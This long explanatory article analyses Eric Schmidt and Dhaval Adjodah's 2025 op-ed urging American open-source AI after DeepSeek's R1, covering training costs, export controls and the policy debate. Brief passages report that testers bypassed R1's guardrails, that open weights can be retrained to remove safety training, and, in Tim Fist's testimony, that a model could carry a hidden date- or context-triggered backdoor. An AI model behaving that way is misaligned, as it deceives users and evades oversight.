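# Eric Schmidt and Dhaval Adjodah's 2025 op-ed on Chinese open-source AI

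## DeepSeek, open weights and Schmidt's views before January 2025

On 28 January 2025 the Washington Post published an op-ed by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dhaval Adjodah, co-founder of MakerMaker.AI. They called the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a "turning point" and urged the United States to step up its open-source AI efforts, according to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025). The op-ed drew notice partly because it appeared a day after DeepSeek's success sent American technology shares down, and partly because Schmidt co-wrote it. TechCrunch's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* lists him among the sceptics of open AI whose minds DeepSeek appeared to have changed.

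### Weights, closed models and chips

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its safety training, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back.

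Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's app or paid interface. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their frontier models (the most capable at a given date) closed in 2024. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models. Strictly, an open-source model is released with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for someone else to rebuild it. Participants in the policy debate often ignore this difference. Schmidt and Adjodah use "open source" to mean open weights, as does DeepSeek.

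Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only the stronger model's text, so it works on closed models too. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a late 2024 essay in Just Security, cites as a sign of distillation that Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes told users it was Anthropic's Claude.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Quartz, the chipmaker Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that moves data between chips more slowly. The slower links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. DeepSeek trained on H800s, and its engineers put much of their effort into scheduling the work so that chips computed while data was in transit.

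### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had led, according to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rated the model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models at the time.

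R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It starts from V3's base model and adds training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had brought to market with its o1 model the previous September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the team tried in its purest form on a trial model, R1-Zero. The model writes 16 answers to a question with a checkable solution, such as a competition mathematics problem. A simple program, rather than a person, checks each answer and assigns it a reward. An answer's score is the difference between its reward and the average of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reasoning was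 hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the team added worked examples and a further round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and explicitly invited others to distill the model. It also released a technical paper and six smaller distilled models, which it had made by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project. Four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two were versions of Meta's Llama, so the release included American models that a Chinese company had further trained to reason.

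The announcement used the phrase "fully open-source", which is wrong by the strict definition. Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* that DeepSeek outlined its training recipe but released neither the recipe itself nor the datasets. Within days, a team at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, started the Open-R1 project to write the missing training code and assemble substitute data.

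OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, against its terms of use. Guo and colleagues state that the base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, though they concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pre-training. These statements concern the base model and do not settle what data DeepSeek used in later stages of training.

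For many businesses, R1's most striking feature was its price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. VentureBeat noted that the ratio was the same for input tokens, at $0.55 against $15. Prices are weak evidence of costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers or at a wide margin because it has no rivals. But because R1's weights were public, any firm with suitable hardware could also offer it, which limited how much DeepSeek or anyone else could later charge.

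### The $5.6 million figure

The most widely repeated figure was a training cost of about $5.6 million, which comes from the V3 report and describes V3, not R1. DeepSeek measured training in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. Its cluster of 2,048 H800s needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of training text, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Two short later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

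| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

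The R1 figures appeared only in a later version of the R1 paper, so nobody outside the company had them when the op-ed came out. The two totals add up to $5.87 million.

DeepSeek warned that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which test what a component contributes by changing it. As a notional rental bill, the figure also leaves out salaries and whatever the company paid for its chips. TechCrunch cited reports that DeepSeek held more than 50,000 of Nvidia's more capable Hopper chips, which, if true, suggests far higher spending. The R1 total also omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, run on other chips.

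The $5.6 million figure is plausible for one successful training run, but it is a very poor estimate of what it took to build a company that could do one. V3's training was still efficient. A more useful comparison, on Simon Willison's weblog, is that Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, about eleven times as many as V3, even though V3 appeared to be the stronger model. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, Andrew Ng (2025) credited the chip embargo with part of this efficiency, because it forced DeepSeek's engineers to get more out of weaker hardware.

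### Schmidt on the American lead

Schmidt had spent years warning Washington about Chinese technology. In August 2020 he said that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, and discussed its final report in 2021 on the Hoover Institution's *The Pacific Century*. TIME quotes his call for an "Apollo program for the age of AI". According to Fortune (2023), he opposed a 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause in work on the most powerful models because he thought it would benefit China.

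Throughout this period, Schmidt thought the United States was well ahead. He saw a wide capability gap, meaning the number of months by which one group of models trails another on the same tests. He told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that America led. In May 2024 he said on Bloomberg that the lead was "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity" (the wording is from CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* and the date is from RADII). That month he also told Nathan Gardels that the lead was about two years, in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview for the magazine Noema. He thought the chip controls were working, but only as a "cost tax", because Chinese developers could still reach the same results with slower chips, at greater expense and with more delay.

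By November, Schmidt had changed his mind. In another Bloomberg interview, to promote his new book, he said of his earlier estimate "I'm now wrong", because Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models within the previous couple of weeks. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he names Qwen and "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan, but not DeepSeek.

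Schmidt returned to Harvard on 18 November 2024. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him as saying that the United States was falling behind, and noted the reversal from the year before. He pointed to Chinese subsidies, a better supply of electricity and Chinese firms' ability to assemble enough chips. He said limits on hardware had "worked for a while". Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), a second account of the event, reports the weaker claim that the two powers "are close" and China is catching up, so it is uncertain whether he said China had pulled ahead. In both accounts, he no longer thought the United States was years ahead.

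Schmidt made the last of these statements on ABC's "This Week". Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* quotes him as saying that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable". ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024) is dated 15 December 2024, shortly before V3 and five weeks before R1, although RADII places the interview in January 2025, which would make it look like a reaction to DeepSeek. R1 therefore cannot have persuaded Schmidt that the American lead had shrunk. If R1 changed his mind, it was about what the United States should do.

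### Schmidt on open weights

There is less evidence of Schmidt's view of open weights, and most of it comes from the Noema interview of 21 May 2024. His 2023 remarks concern the pace of development and the rivalry with China. In the interview, he said that published weights "immediately go throughout the world", and he listed China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea among the places they go. On a recent visit to China, he had found that essentially all the work he saw began with Western open models, which Chinese developers then improved. He did not disagree with the chip controls, but he was "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source". In nuclear policy, where the term comes from, proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who cannot then be made to give it up.

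Schmidt told Gardels that developers should use training on human feedback to build guardrails into open models that "evil people" could not undo. He also expected a future with a few extremely powerful systems under military guard and many weaker ones in general circulation. In effect, he opposed releasing powerful models without durable safeguards, but he did not ask for a ban and left room for open weights for weaker models.

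The condition is hard to meet because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and R1 did not meet it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training by others could compromise the model's safety protections, and Meyer reported that independent testers had bypassed R1's guardrails with common techniques, without retraining it. By the standard Schmidt set in May 2024, R1 was the kind of release to worry about.

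Two later statements bear on the question indirectly. At Harvard in November, Schmidt said that software is "almost impossible to bottle". If he is right, a country gains less by keeping its own models closed. In December he co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024), an essay urging the United States and its partners to prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with advanced models. He was evidently still concerned about misuse a month before the op-ed.

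In the Noema interview, Schmidt expressed no fear that America might have too few open models. He assumed that the West supplied them and China built on them. R1 upset that assumption, which alone could lead someone from the interview's position to the op-ed's, even if their concerns about misuse had been right and still applied.

### Washington in late 2024

On 1 November 2024, soon after Schmidt complained about Chinese use of Western models, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill would have let the government extend export controls from chips to AI models. Because anyone can download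 open weights, publishing them is in effect exporting them, and Just Security's essay warned that the law could amount to a ban on open-weight releases by American developers.

Supporters of restriction argued that hostile users can remove an open model's safety features, that its developer cannot see what those users do with it, and that a Chinese competitor gets for free what an American company spent heavily to build. The government was divided. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on such policy, had recently issued a report that recognised the benefits of open models and recommended embracing them.

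The Llama case was also weaker than it sounded, because the model dated from early 2023 and by late 2024 Chinese companies had their own models that matched or surpassed many American ones. Just Security's contributors were more concerned about adoption, meaning how widely people download, run and build upon a model. They argued that many countries cannot afford to train a frontier model and will build on whichever open one is good and available. If American developers had to withdraw, these countries would build on Chinese models. This argument was published before R1 existed, and Schmidt and Adjodah made much the same one in January.

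## What the op-ed argued

Schmidt and Adjodah published their op-ed eight days after DeepSeek released R1. This account relies on quotations and summaries from other sources, chiefly Xinhua, rather than on the full text.

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later became a technology investor and philanthropist. Schmidt Sciences' *Dhaval Adjodah* lists Adjodah as a fellow of the philanthropic organisation, which Schmidt co-founded, and says he works on funding AI research. He has a master's degree in technology policy and a doctorate from MIT, where he drew on research into social cognition to reduce the data needed for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method behind R1. His company, MakerMaker.AI, builds software agents that propose, run and analyse machine-learning experiments. It has eight employees, according to Built In LA's *MakerMaker.AI*.

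### The argument in steps

The case for American open-source AI rests on three claims:

1. DeepSeek's models rival the best closed American models, and DeepSeek built them with fewer resources.
2. Chinese developers commonly publish their models' weights, while American developers other than Meta rarely do.
3. Whoever supplies the open models that others build on gains a lasting advantage.

Schmidt and Adjodah concluded that the United States must support an open ecosystem as well as its closed models. Their conclusion depends on an unstated claim about a lasting advantage. Without that claim, R1 looks more like a gift to American companies, which could download the model, learn from the paper and carry on as before. Schmidt came closer to stating the assumption in February. According to Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*, which quotes the Financial Times,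 he warned that western countries must focus on building open-source models or risk losing the race to China.

### Whether DeepSeek matched the best closed models

The op-ed took OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the standard for closed models, but neither was a good choice, because o3 was not yet publicly available and Claude 3 Opus was outdated. VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini* reports that OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but at first offered it only to selected outside researchers for safety testing. The smaller o3-mini came out on 31 January (OpenAI, 2025), three days after the op-ed, and o3 itself followed in April. Claude 3 Opus dated from March 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overtaken it by June.

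The fairer comparison that week was with o1, which OpenAI had fully released in December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged in *On DeepSeek's r1* that R1 was "still a notch below o1" in output quality, and further behind o1 Pro and the unreleased o3. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* calls this the early consensus, but adds that on many tasks R1 was well ahead of everything except o1 and o3. R1 was weaker at software engineering, follow-up questions and very long inputs.

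R1 was a serious rival to the best publicly available model, though not as good, and nobody outside OpenAI's circle of testers could compare it with o3. That is probably enough for the op-ed's argument, since a developer choosing a model to build on may accept slightly worse answers at about a twenty-seventh of the price. Mowshowitz also pointed out that price matters more than usual for reasoning models, because they give better answers when they do more computation on each question, and a lower price lets users afford more of it.

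DeepSeek's published figures support the claim about fewer resources for its training runs, but the company's total spending is unknown. The claim also concerns how DeepSeek trained its models, not how it released them, and the company could have made the same engineering gains while keeping the weights private. Openness therefore doesn't explain the models' quality, though it does explain why they could spread so quickly and why outsiders could study them.

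### Janus-Pro and DALL-E 3

Schmidt and Adjodah also praised Janus-Pro, which DeepSeek had released the day before. The model interprets and generates images, and its larger version has 7 billion weights. In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the model with other image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, on two tests of how faithfully a model follows instructions. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. DPG-Bench uses 1,065 long, detailed prompts.

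| Test | Janus-Pro-7B | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, position of objects | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GenEval, matching colours to objects | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 84.19 | 83.50 | 84.08 |

These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they put Janus-Pro ahead. However, about 70 percent of its lead over DALL-E 3 on GenEval comes from two of the six categories, placing objects and matching colours to them. On DPG-Bench, Janus-Pro leads by less than one point overall, and DALL-E 3 scored higher in four of the five categories.

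DALL-E 3 was also an old model to compare against, since OpenAI had published its paper on it in 2023. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an earlier ranking by users' votes in which DALL-E 3 was already a distant third behind Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3.

The two tests also don't measure image quality. Janus-Pro's images were only 384 by 384 pixels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the images lacked fine detail, for instance in small faces. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek Janus-Pro*, asked the model for a raccoon holding a sign with the words "I love trash" and got a raccoon with a mostly garbled sign. In March, HKU (2025) published a business-school evaluation of 22 image-generating models. Products from ByteDance and Baidu were among the best at creating new images, while Janus-Pro did less well.

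The Hong Kong result supports the view that Chinese companies were strong in image generation, but it fits poorly with an argument about openness, because ByteDance and Baidu offered those products as services and did not release the weights. Even Janus-Pro had a DeepSeek licence that Willison called "not fully open source", unlike R1's MIT licence. Janus-Pro is a weak example of an open Chinese model beating the best American one.

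### Who published weights, and what others could do with them

There was good evidence that Chinese developers favoured open release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Alibaba published the weights of over 100 models in the Qwen 2.5 series in 2024, and that China's 14th Five-Year Plan had made open source part of national digital strategy. It also describes the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot as having moved from hybrid strategies to more open ones, so openness was a growing tendency that not every Chinese company had always followed. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, the large model it announced in the same week as the op-ed.

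The op-ed should have named more American exceptions than Meta. Google and Microsoft had published the weights of smaller models, Gemma and Phi, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had released its OLMo models with training data and code. But the contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones was fair for the most capable models. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) had drawn it between DeepSeek and the closed OpenAI and Anthropic the day before the op-ed.

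The op-ed was less careful about what open weights allow. It described them as something anyone can reproduce, which conflates copying a model with retraining it. Anyone with enough storage can download a copy, but retraining the model from scratch to get the same or similar weights requires the training data, the code and millions of hours of chip time. Prospect noted that people could download DeepSeek's model and run it on a powerful enough computer, but could not review its training data. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* quotes the computer scientist James Landay as saying that outsiders cannot properly test, reproduce or challenge a model unless its developer also shares the training data.

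Publishing weights for others to copy is enough if the aim of the op-ed's advice is to have many people use American models. But universities and small companies would also need data, code and computing power to learn how to build frontier models.

### Three kinds of supremacy

Schmidt and Adjodah's larger concern was American supremacy in AI, which could mean having the best model, having the most users, or supplying the models that others build on. A country can do one of these without the others, and the evidence available in January 2025 differed for each.

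The United States still had the best models. R1 was slightly behind o1, and OpenAI had already shown o3 to testers. But R1 showed that the lead was short, perhaps months, and that a closed model's advantage could shrink soon after its release.

DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's American App Store seven days after R1's release, according to Yuan and Harrison (2025), in *AI Progress*. This was striking for a little-known company, but download rankings count new installations over a short period, not how many people use an app or keep using it. ChatGPT already had about 300 million weekly users in December. The app is also poor evidence about open weights, because its users send questions to DeepSeek's servers, much as ChatGPT users send them to OpenAI's, and don't need access to the weights.

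The op-ed's argument depends on supremacy in the sense of supplying the models that others build on, and R1 made that a realistic aim for a Chinese company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025), published five days before the op-ed, called open models important to the economic and technological competition between the United States and China. It pointed out that the smallest of R1's distilled versions could run on a recent iPhone. Developers could adapt such models for tasks that would be much more expensive with a frontier model. But the op-ed appeared only eight days after R1's release, far too early to know whether many developers would do so, let alone whether they would stay with DeepSeek.

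A supplier's advantage might last because developers write tools for a particular family of models, learn its quirks and share their adapted versions, which makes that family more attractive to the next developer. The supplier's choices can also affect products built on its model. Prospect observed that DeepSeek was unlikely to give a neutral opinion on Taiwanese independence, and a company building on it would inherit that behaviour unless it trained the model to behave differently.

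The history of Meta's Llama suggests more caution. Chinese developers had started from Western open models and by late 2024 had strong ones of their own. Supplying these models had therefore not given America a lasting advantage over China, and had probably helped China catch up. Switching is also fairly cheap, because a company can download a competing open model for free and repeat its adaptations. There were many competitors, and a column in the Taipei Times (2025) described similar open models under development across the world. A supplier seems likely to keep its position only by continuing to release good models. If so, a single American release would achieve little, and the country would need developers willing to publish the weights of strong models year after year.

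### The three recommendations

Xinhua reports that Schmidt called for more open-source work, for more investment in infrastructure and initiatives such as Stargate, and for leading research labs to share their training methods.

The argument most directly supports more open-source work in the United States. If American developers published stronger models, companies at home and abroad would have an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. But paying for this work would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same access. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes its money from advertising. A larger American open ecosystem would therefore need more companies with another source of income, or public or philanthropic money.

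The op-ed's recommendation on Stargate serves the half of its conclusion about keeping closed models strong. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX had announced the project on 21 January, with plans to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. It would give a closed developer far more computing power, and its purpose did not require OpenAI to publish weights. The recommendation is slightly at odds with the claim that DeepSeek had competed with fewer resources, though the two are compatible, because a lab that adopts DeepSeek's efficient methods can get still more from a larger supply of chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also recommended that Washington increase its incentives for AI, but with some of the investment going to everyday applications for businesses and consumers as well as to the most ambitious systems,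 which would do more for adoption than a data centre for one company.

Sharing training methods would have the most complicated effects. DeepSeek had explained how it taught R1 to reason, while OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained o1. If American labs published similar explanations, universities and start-ups would not have to rediscover the methods, and rival labs would waste less effort on approaches that others had found not to work. But Chinese researchers would read the same papers. Schmidt and Adjodah wanted the United States to be ahead, and a country that is ahead in methods gives away more than it receives when labs share them.

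The advice makes more sense if the American advantage lies elsewhere. If both countries know the same methods but American labs have more and better chips, those labs can apply the methods on a larger scale and keep that part of their lead. CSIS made the related argument that faster technology cycles and wider adoption favour countries with lively start-ups, high-end laboratories and plenty of venture capital. The chip argument depends on the chip controls continuing to work reasonably well, and it is weakest for methods that save computing power, which are most useful to labs short of chips. Labs can also publish methods while withholding weights, or do the reverse, so the advice to publish methods and the call for more open models need separate defences.

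### What Schmidt changed and what he kept

Schmidt's aim had not changed since he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. At that time, he wrote in *The AI Revolution and Strategic Competition with China* that AI would reorganise the world and that "the democratic world must lead that process." In the op-ed, he and Adjodah still treated AI as a contest that the United States should win, and they still wanted strong closed models and heavy investment.

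The op-ed's call for the United States to produce more open models was new advice from Schmidt. Eight months earlier he had called for durable safeguards on such models, but none of the op-ed's three recommendations concerned safeguards. Competition with China is a reason to publish American weights, but it does not make them harder to misuse.

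## Support and objections, February to August 2025

### First reactions

Early coverage mostly summarised the op-ed. TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt says DeepSeek marks a ‘turning point’* (2025) came out the same day and recalled Schmidt's claim from the previous year that America was two or three years ahead. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, issued a short report that China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN carried. The report repeated the op-ed's recommendations and favourable description of DeepSeek, but did not mention Adjodah.

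No substantial published rebuttal seems to address the op-ed by name. The closest is a Slashdot comment thread under an extract from an interview Schmidt gave the Financial Times two weeks after the op-ed. Several commenters thought he was contradicting himself, because a country in a race does not share its plans with its rival. Another replied that when Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, outsiders improved it in ways Meta did not have the staff to explore.

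These are only forum comments, but the objection is serious, and Schmidt had come close to making it in May 2024, when he complained that Chinese developers were building on Western open models. How much it matters depends on how far the published model is ahead of Chinese ones. By January 2025 Chinese developers had strong models of their own, so an American model at R1's level would have given them little, while one well ahead of theirs would have given them much more.

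Most of the 2025 dispute over open weights did not refer to Schmidt and Adjodah, and some of the main contributions appeared before their op-ed or within a day or two of it.

### Influence through open models

Andrew Ng, who teaches and invests in AI, argued for openness in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*. He expected many companies to build on open models whatever Washington did. He argued that if the United States kept obstructing open models, China would dominate that part of the supply chain, and businesses would end up using models that reflect Chinese values. He blamed American companies that had lobbied for regulation by playing up hypothetical dangers such as human extinction.

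Some evidence supported the worry about values. TechCrunch cites a test in which R1 refused to answer 85 percent of prompts related to China. But people can retrain an open model, and in February the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer such questions.

Retraining is less reassuring if nobody knows what to look for. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House science subcommittee in April that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain date, or until it detects that it is running inside an American organisation. He said there is no good way to find such a backdoor (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He thought the danger was slight for chatbots and greater for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Fist did not point to a Chinese model with a backdoor, so the danger remains only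 a possibility, but it is a better reason to want American open models than R1's visible censorship is.

Dean Ball, who published *Open-Source AI and the Future* in his own newsletter five days before the op-ed, focused mainly on customers abroad. A developing country might want AI to run schools or emergency services, but its government may be unwilling to send all its data to a foreign company, or its laws may forbid it. Such a country could not use a closed model on an American server, however good, but it could run an open model on its own machines. Ball expected "soft power" to go to whoever built the most widely used systems of this kind. He also thought the lead in model quality was too short-lived to rely on.

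Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, took a similar view in The Hill in February. The Center quotes his advice that America keep powerful models openly available "instead of pulling up the drawbridge". On a Lawfare podcast, he suggested that China might use open weights to spread its technology and make other countries dependent on Chinese industry. In an earlier article, Brooks and Fang had recommended that the United States do much the same, which they called "open-source diplomacy". They listed "lasting dependencies" on American industry among the benefits.

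All of this assumes that users stay with the model they start with, which is also the op-ed's weak point. Fist suggested that large organisations might, because their slow procedures for approving new software could make their first choice of open model "sticky" even if a better one is free to download. He reported more than 12 million downloads of DeepSeek's models, against 24 million for Meta's. But download counts don't measure how many organisations had settled on a model, and the procurement argument applies much less to start-ups and individual developers, who can switch quickly.

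The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest supporter of openness. Martin Casado, one of its partners, told TechCrunch that open source does not "in some way enable China" and that stopping American companies from publishing models only limits the spread of American technology. The first claim is too strong, because Chinese developers had learned a good deal from Llama. Casado's colleague Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, argued that the Biden administration had tried to stop China from copying American open models, but a Chinese company then released one that American companies wanted to copy. He also wrote that Biden's executive order sought to bar open source as a security threat. In fact, the order commissioned a study of open weights, and the resulting report recommended embracing them.

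Rampell's view of a free Chinese model as a gift complicates the op-ed's case, because if American firms can build profitable products on one, the country may not need to supply its own. Rampell avoided this conclusion by warning that an adversary who controls a model could use it to distort the truth, so the argument again rests on concerns about values and backdoors.

Several of these people had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all of which publish models, and had campaigned against the regulations that Casado criticised. Ng builds applications, and he was pleased that others had spent billions on models he could now use for a few dollars. Brooks had run public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models, and his co-author Michelle Fang worked for Cerebras, an AI computing firm. These interests do not refute their arguments.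 They were mostly interests in having cheap open models, whatever country they came from, and Ng's teams had already been using Alibaba's Qwen for months.

### Chips

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). People who thought computing power would decide the race disputed the comparison.

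Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the previous year's American leaders should cost a third or a quarter as much. DeepSeek's V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he generously counted as another factor of two, so about an eighth of the cost would have been normal. By his account, DeepSeek had at best kept up with the trend, producing a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. He said the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

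Amodei was less impressed by R1. Reasoning training was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce once V3 existed, and the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later published supports his guess. He expected this period to end quickly as companies scaled up. By 2026 or 2027, he thought, the best systems would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

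Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits from rules that hold back a foreign competitor, but Amodei's reasoning is still a good answer to anyone who took R1 as proof that resources no longer mattered. It makes the op-ed's first claim, that DeepSeek had matched the best closed models with fewer resources, a weaker guide to the future. It weakens the op-ed's advice much less, because Amodei did not argue against open release. Even if the supply of chips determines who can train the best model, a developer in Jakarta may download a different one.

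Fist agreed with Amodei about chips and with Schmidt about open models. He called export controls the "main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity and put DeepSeek about eight months behind, citing Amodei's essay for that figure. In the same testimony, he said export controls are no substitute for competing, and he asked Congress to fund prizes for American open models and to have the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, host them.

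The CSIS analysis also denied that R1 was a Sputnik moment, because the Soviet Union built its satellite largely without American technology, while DeepSeek relied on American chips. It recommended tax credits or faster depreciation for private investment in open-source AI, along with narrower and better-enforced chip controls. CSIS expected a shortage of chips to stop China from offering AI services worldwide, since answering users' questions also takes computing power. Releasing open weights partly avoids that shortage, because whoever downloads the model supplies the chips, so export controls may give Chinese developers another reason to publish their models.

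Others doubted that the controls worked at all. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that they might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. V3's training was elaborately scheduled around slow links between chips, which suggests that the controls did shape the work. But DeepSeek was not necessarily better off as a result. Fist quotes its founder as saying that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

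### Weights that cannot be recalled

Five weeks after the op-ed, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, an important statement of the case for caution. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the United States deter rival states from seizing AI dominance, strengthen its own economy and military with AI, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They particularly feared the "widespread proliferation of capable AI hackers and virologists".

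For this last aim, they wanted governments to track advanced chips, and developers to build in safeguards and protect their most capable models' weights from theft. Publishing such weights gives rogue actors what they would otherwise have to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe released weights as "irreversibly proliferated". They reject a hands-off policy under which American companies would keep publishing advanced models without restriction, and treat open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist as a red line.

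The paper's position is closer to the op-ed's than this sounds, as its appendix answer to a question about open-weight models shows. The three say that open weights have clear benefits, which should be weighed against the drawbacks case by case. They call it irresponsible to release models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that only models with advanced abilities in virology or cyberattack should be restricted, which would still allow most of the open models that businesses and universities might want.

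The two positions are therefore compatible if the op-ed's advice applies only to models below a certain level of capability. None of its reported recommendations sets such a limit, so the limit has to come from Schmidt's other work. His May 2024 interview with Noema had already left room for open weights only in weaker models. TechCrunch's description of him as a sceptic whose mind DeepSeek had changed is thus only partly right. R1 seems to have made him keener on American open models below the limit, but it does not seem to have persuaded him to drop the limit.

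He repeated both parts of this view at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025), he recalled promoting Android, Google's open-source phone system, and said that openness helps technology advance because more people can take part. He then warned that anyone can use an open model and remove its restrictions, and said that companies can control closed models more easily.

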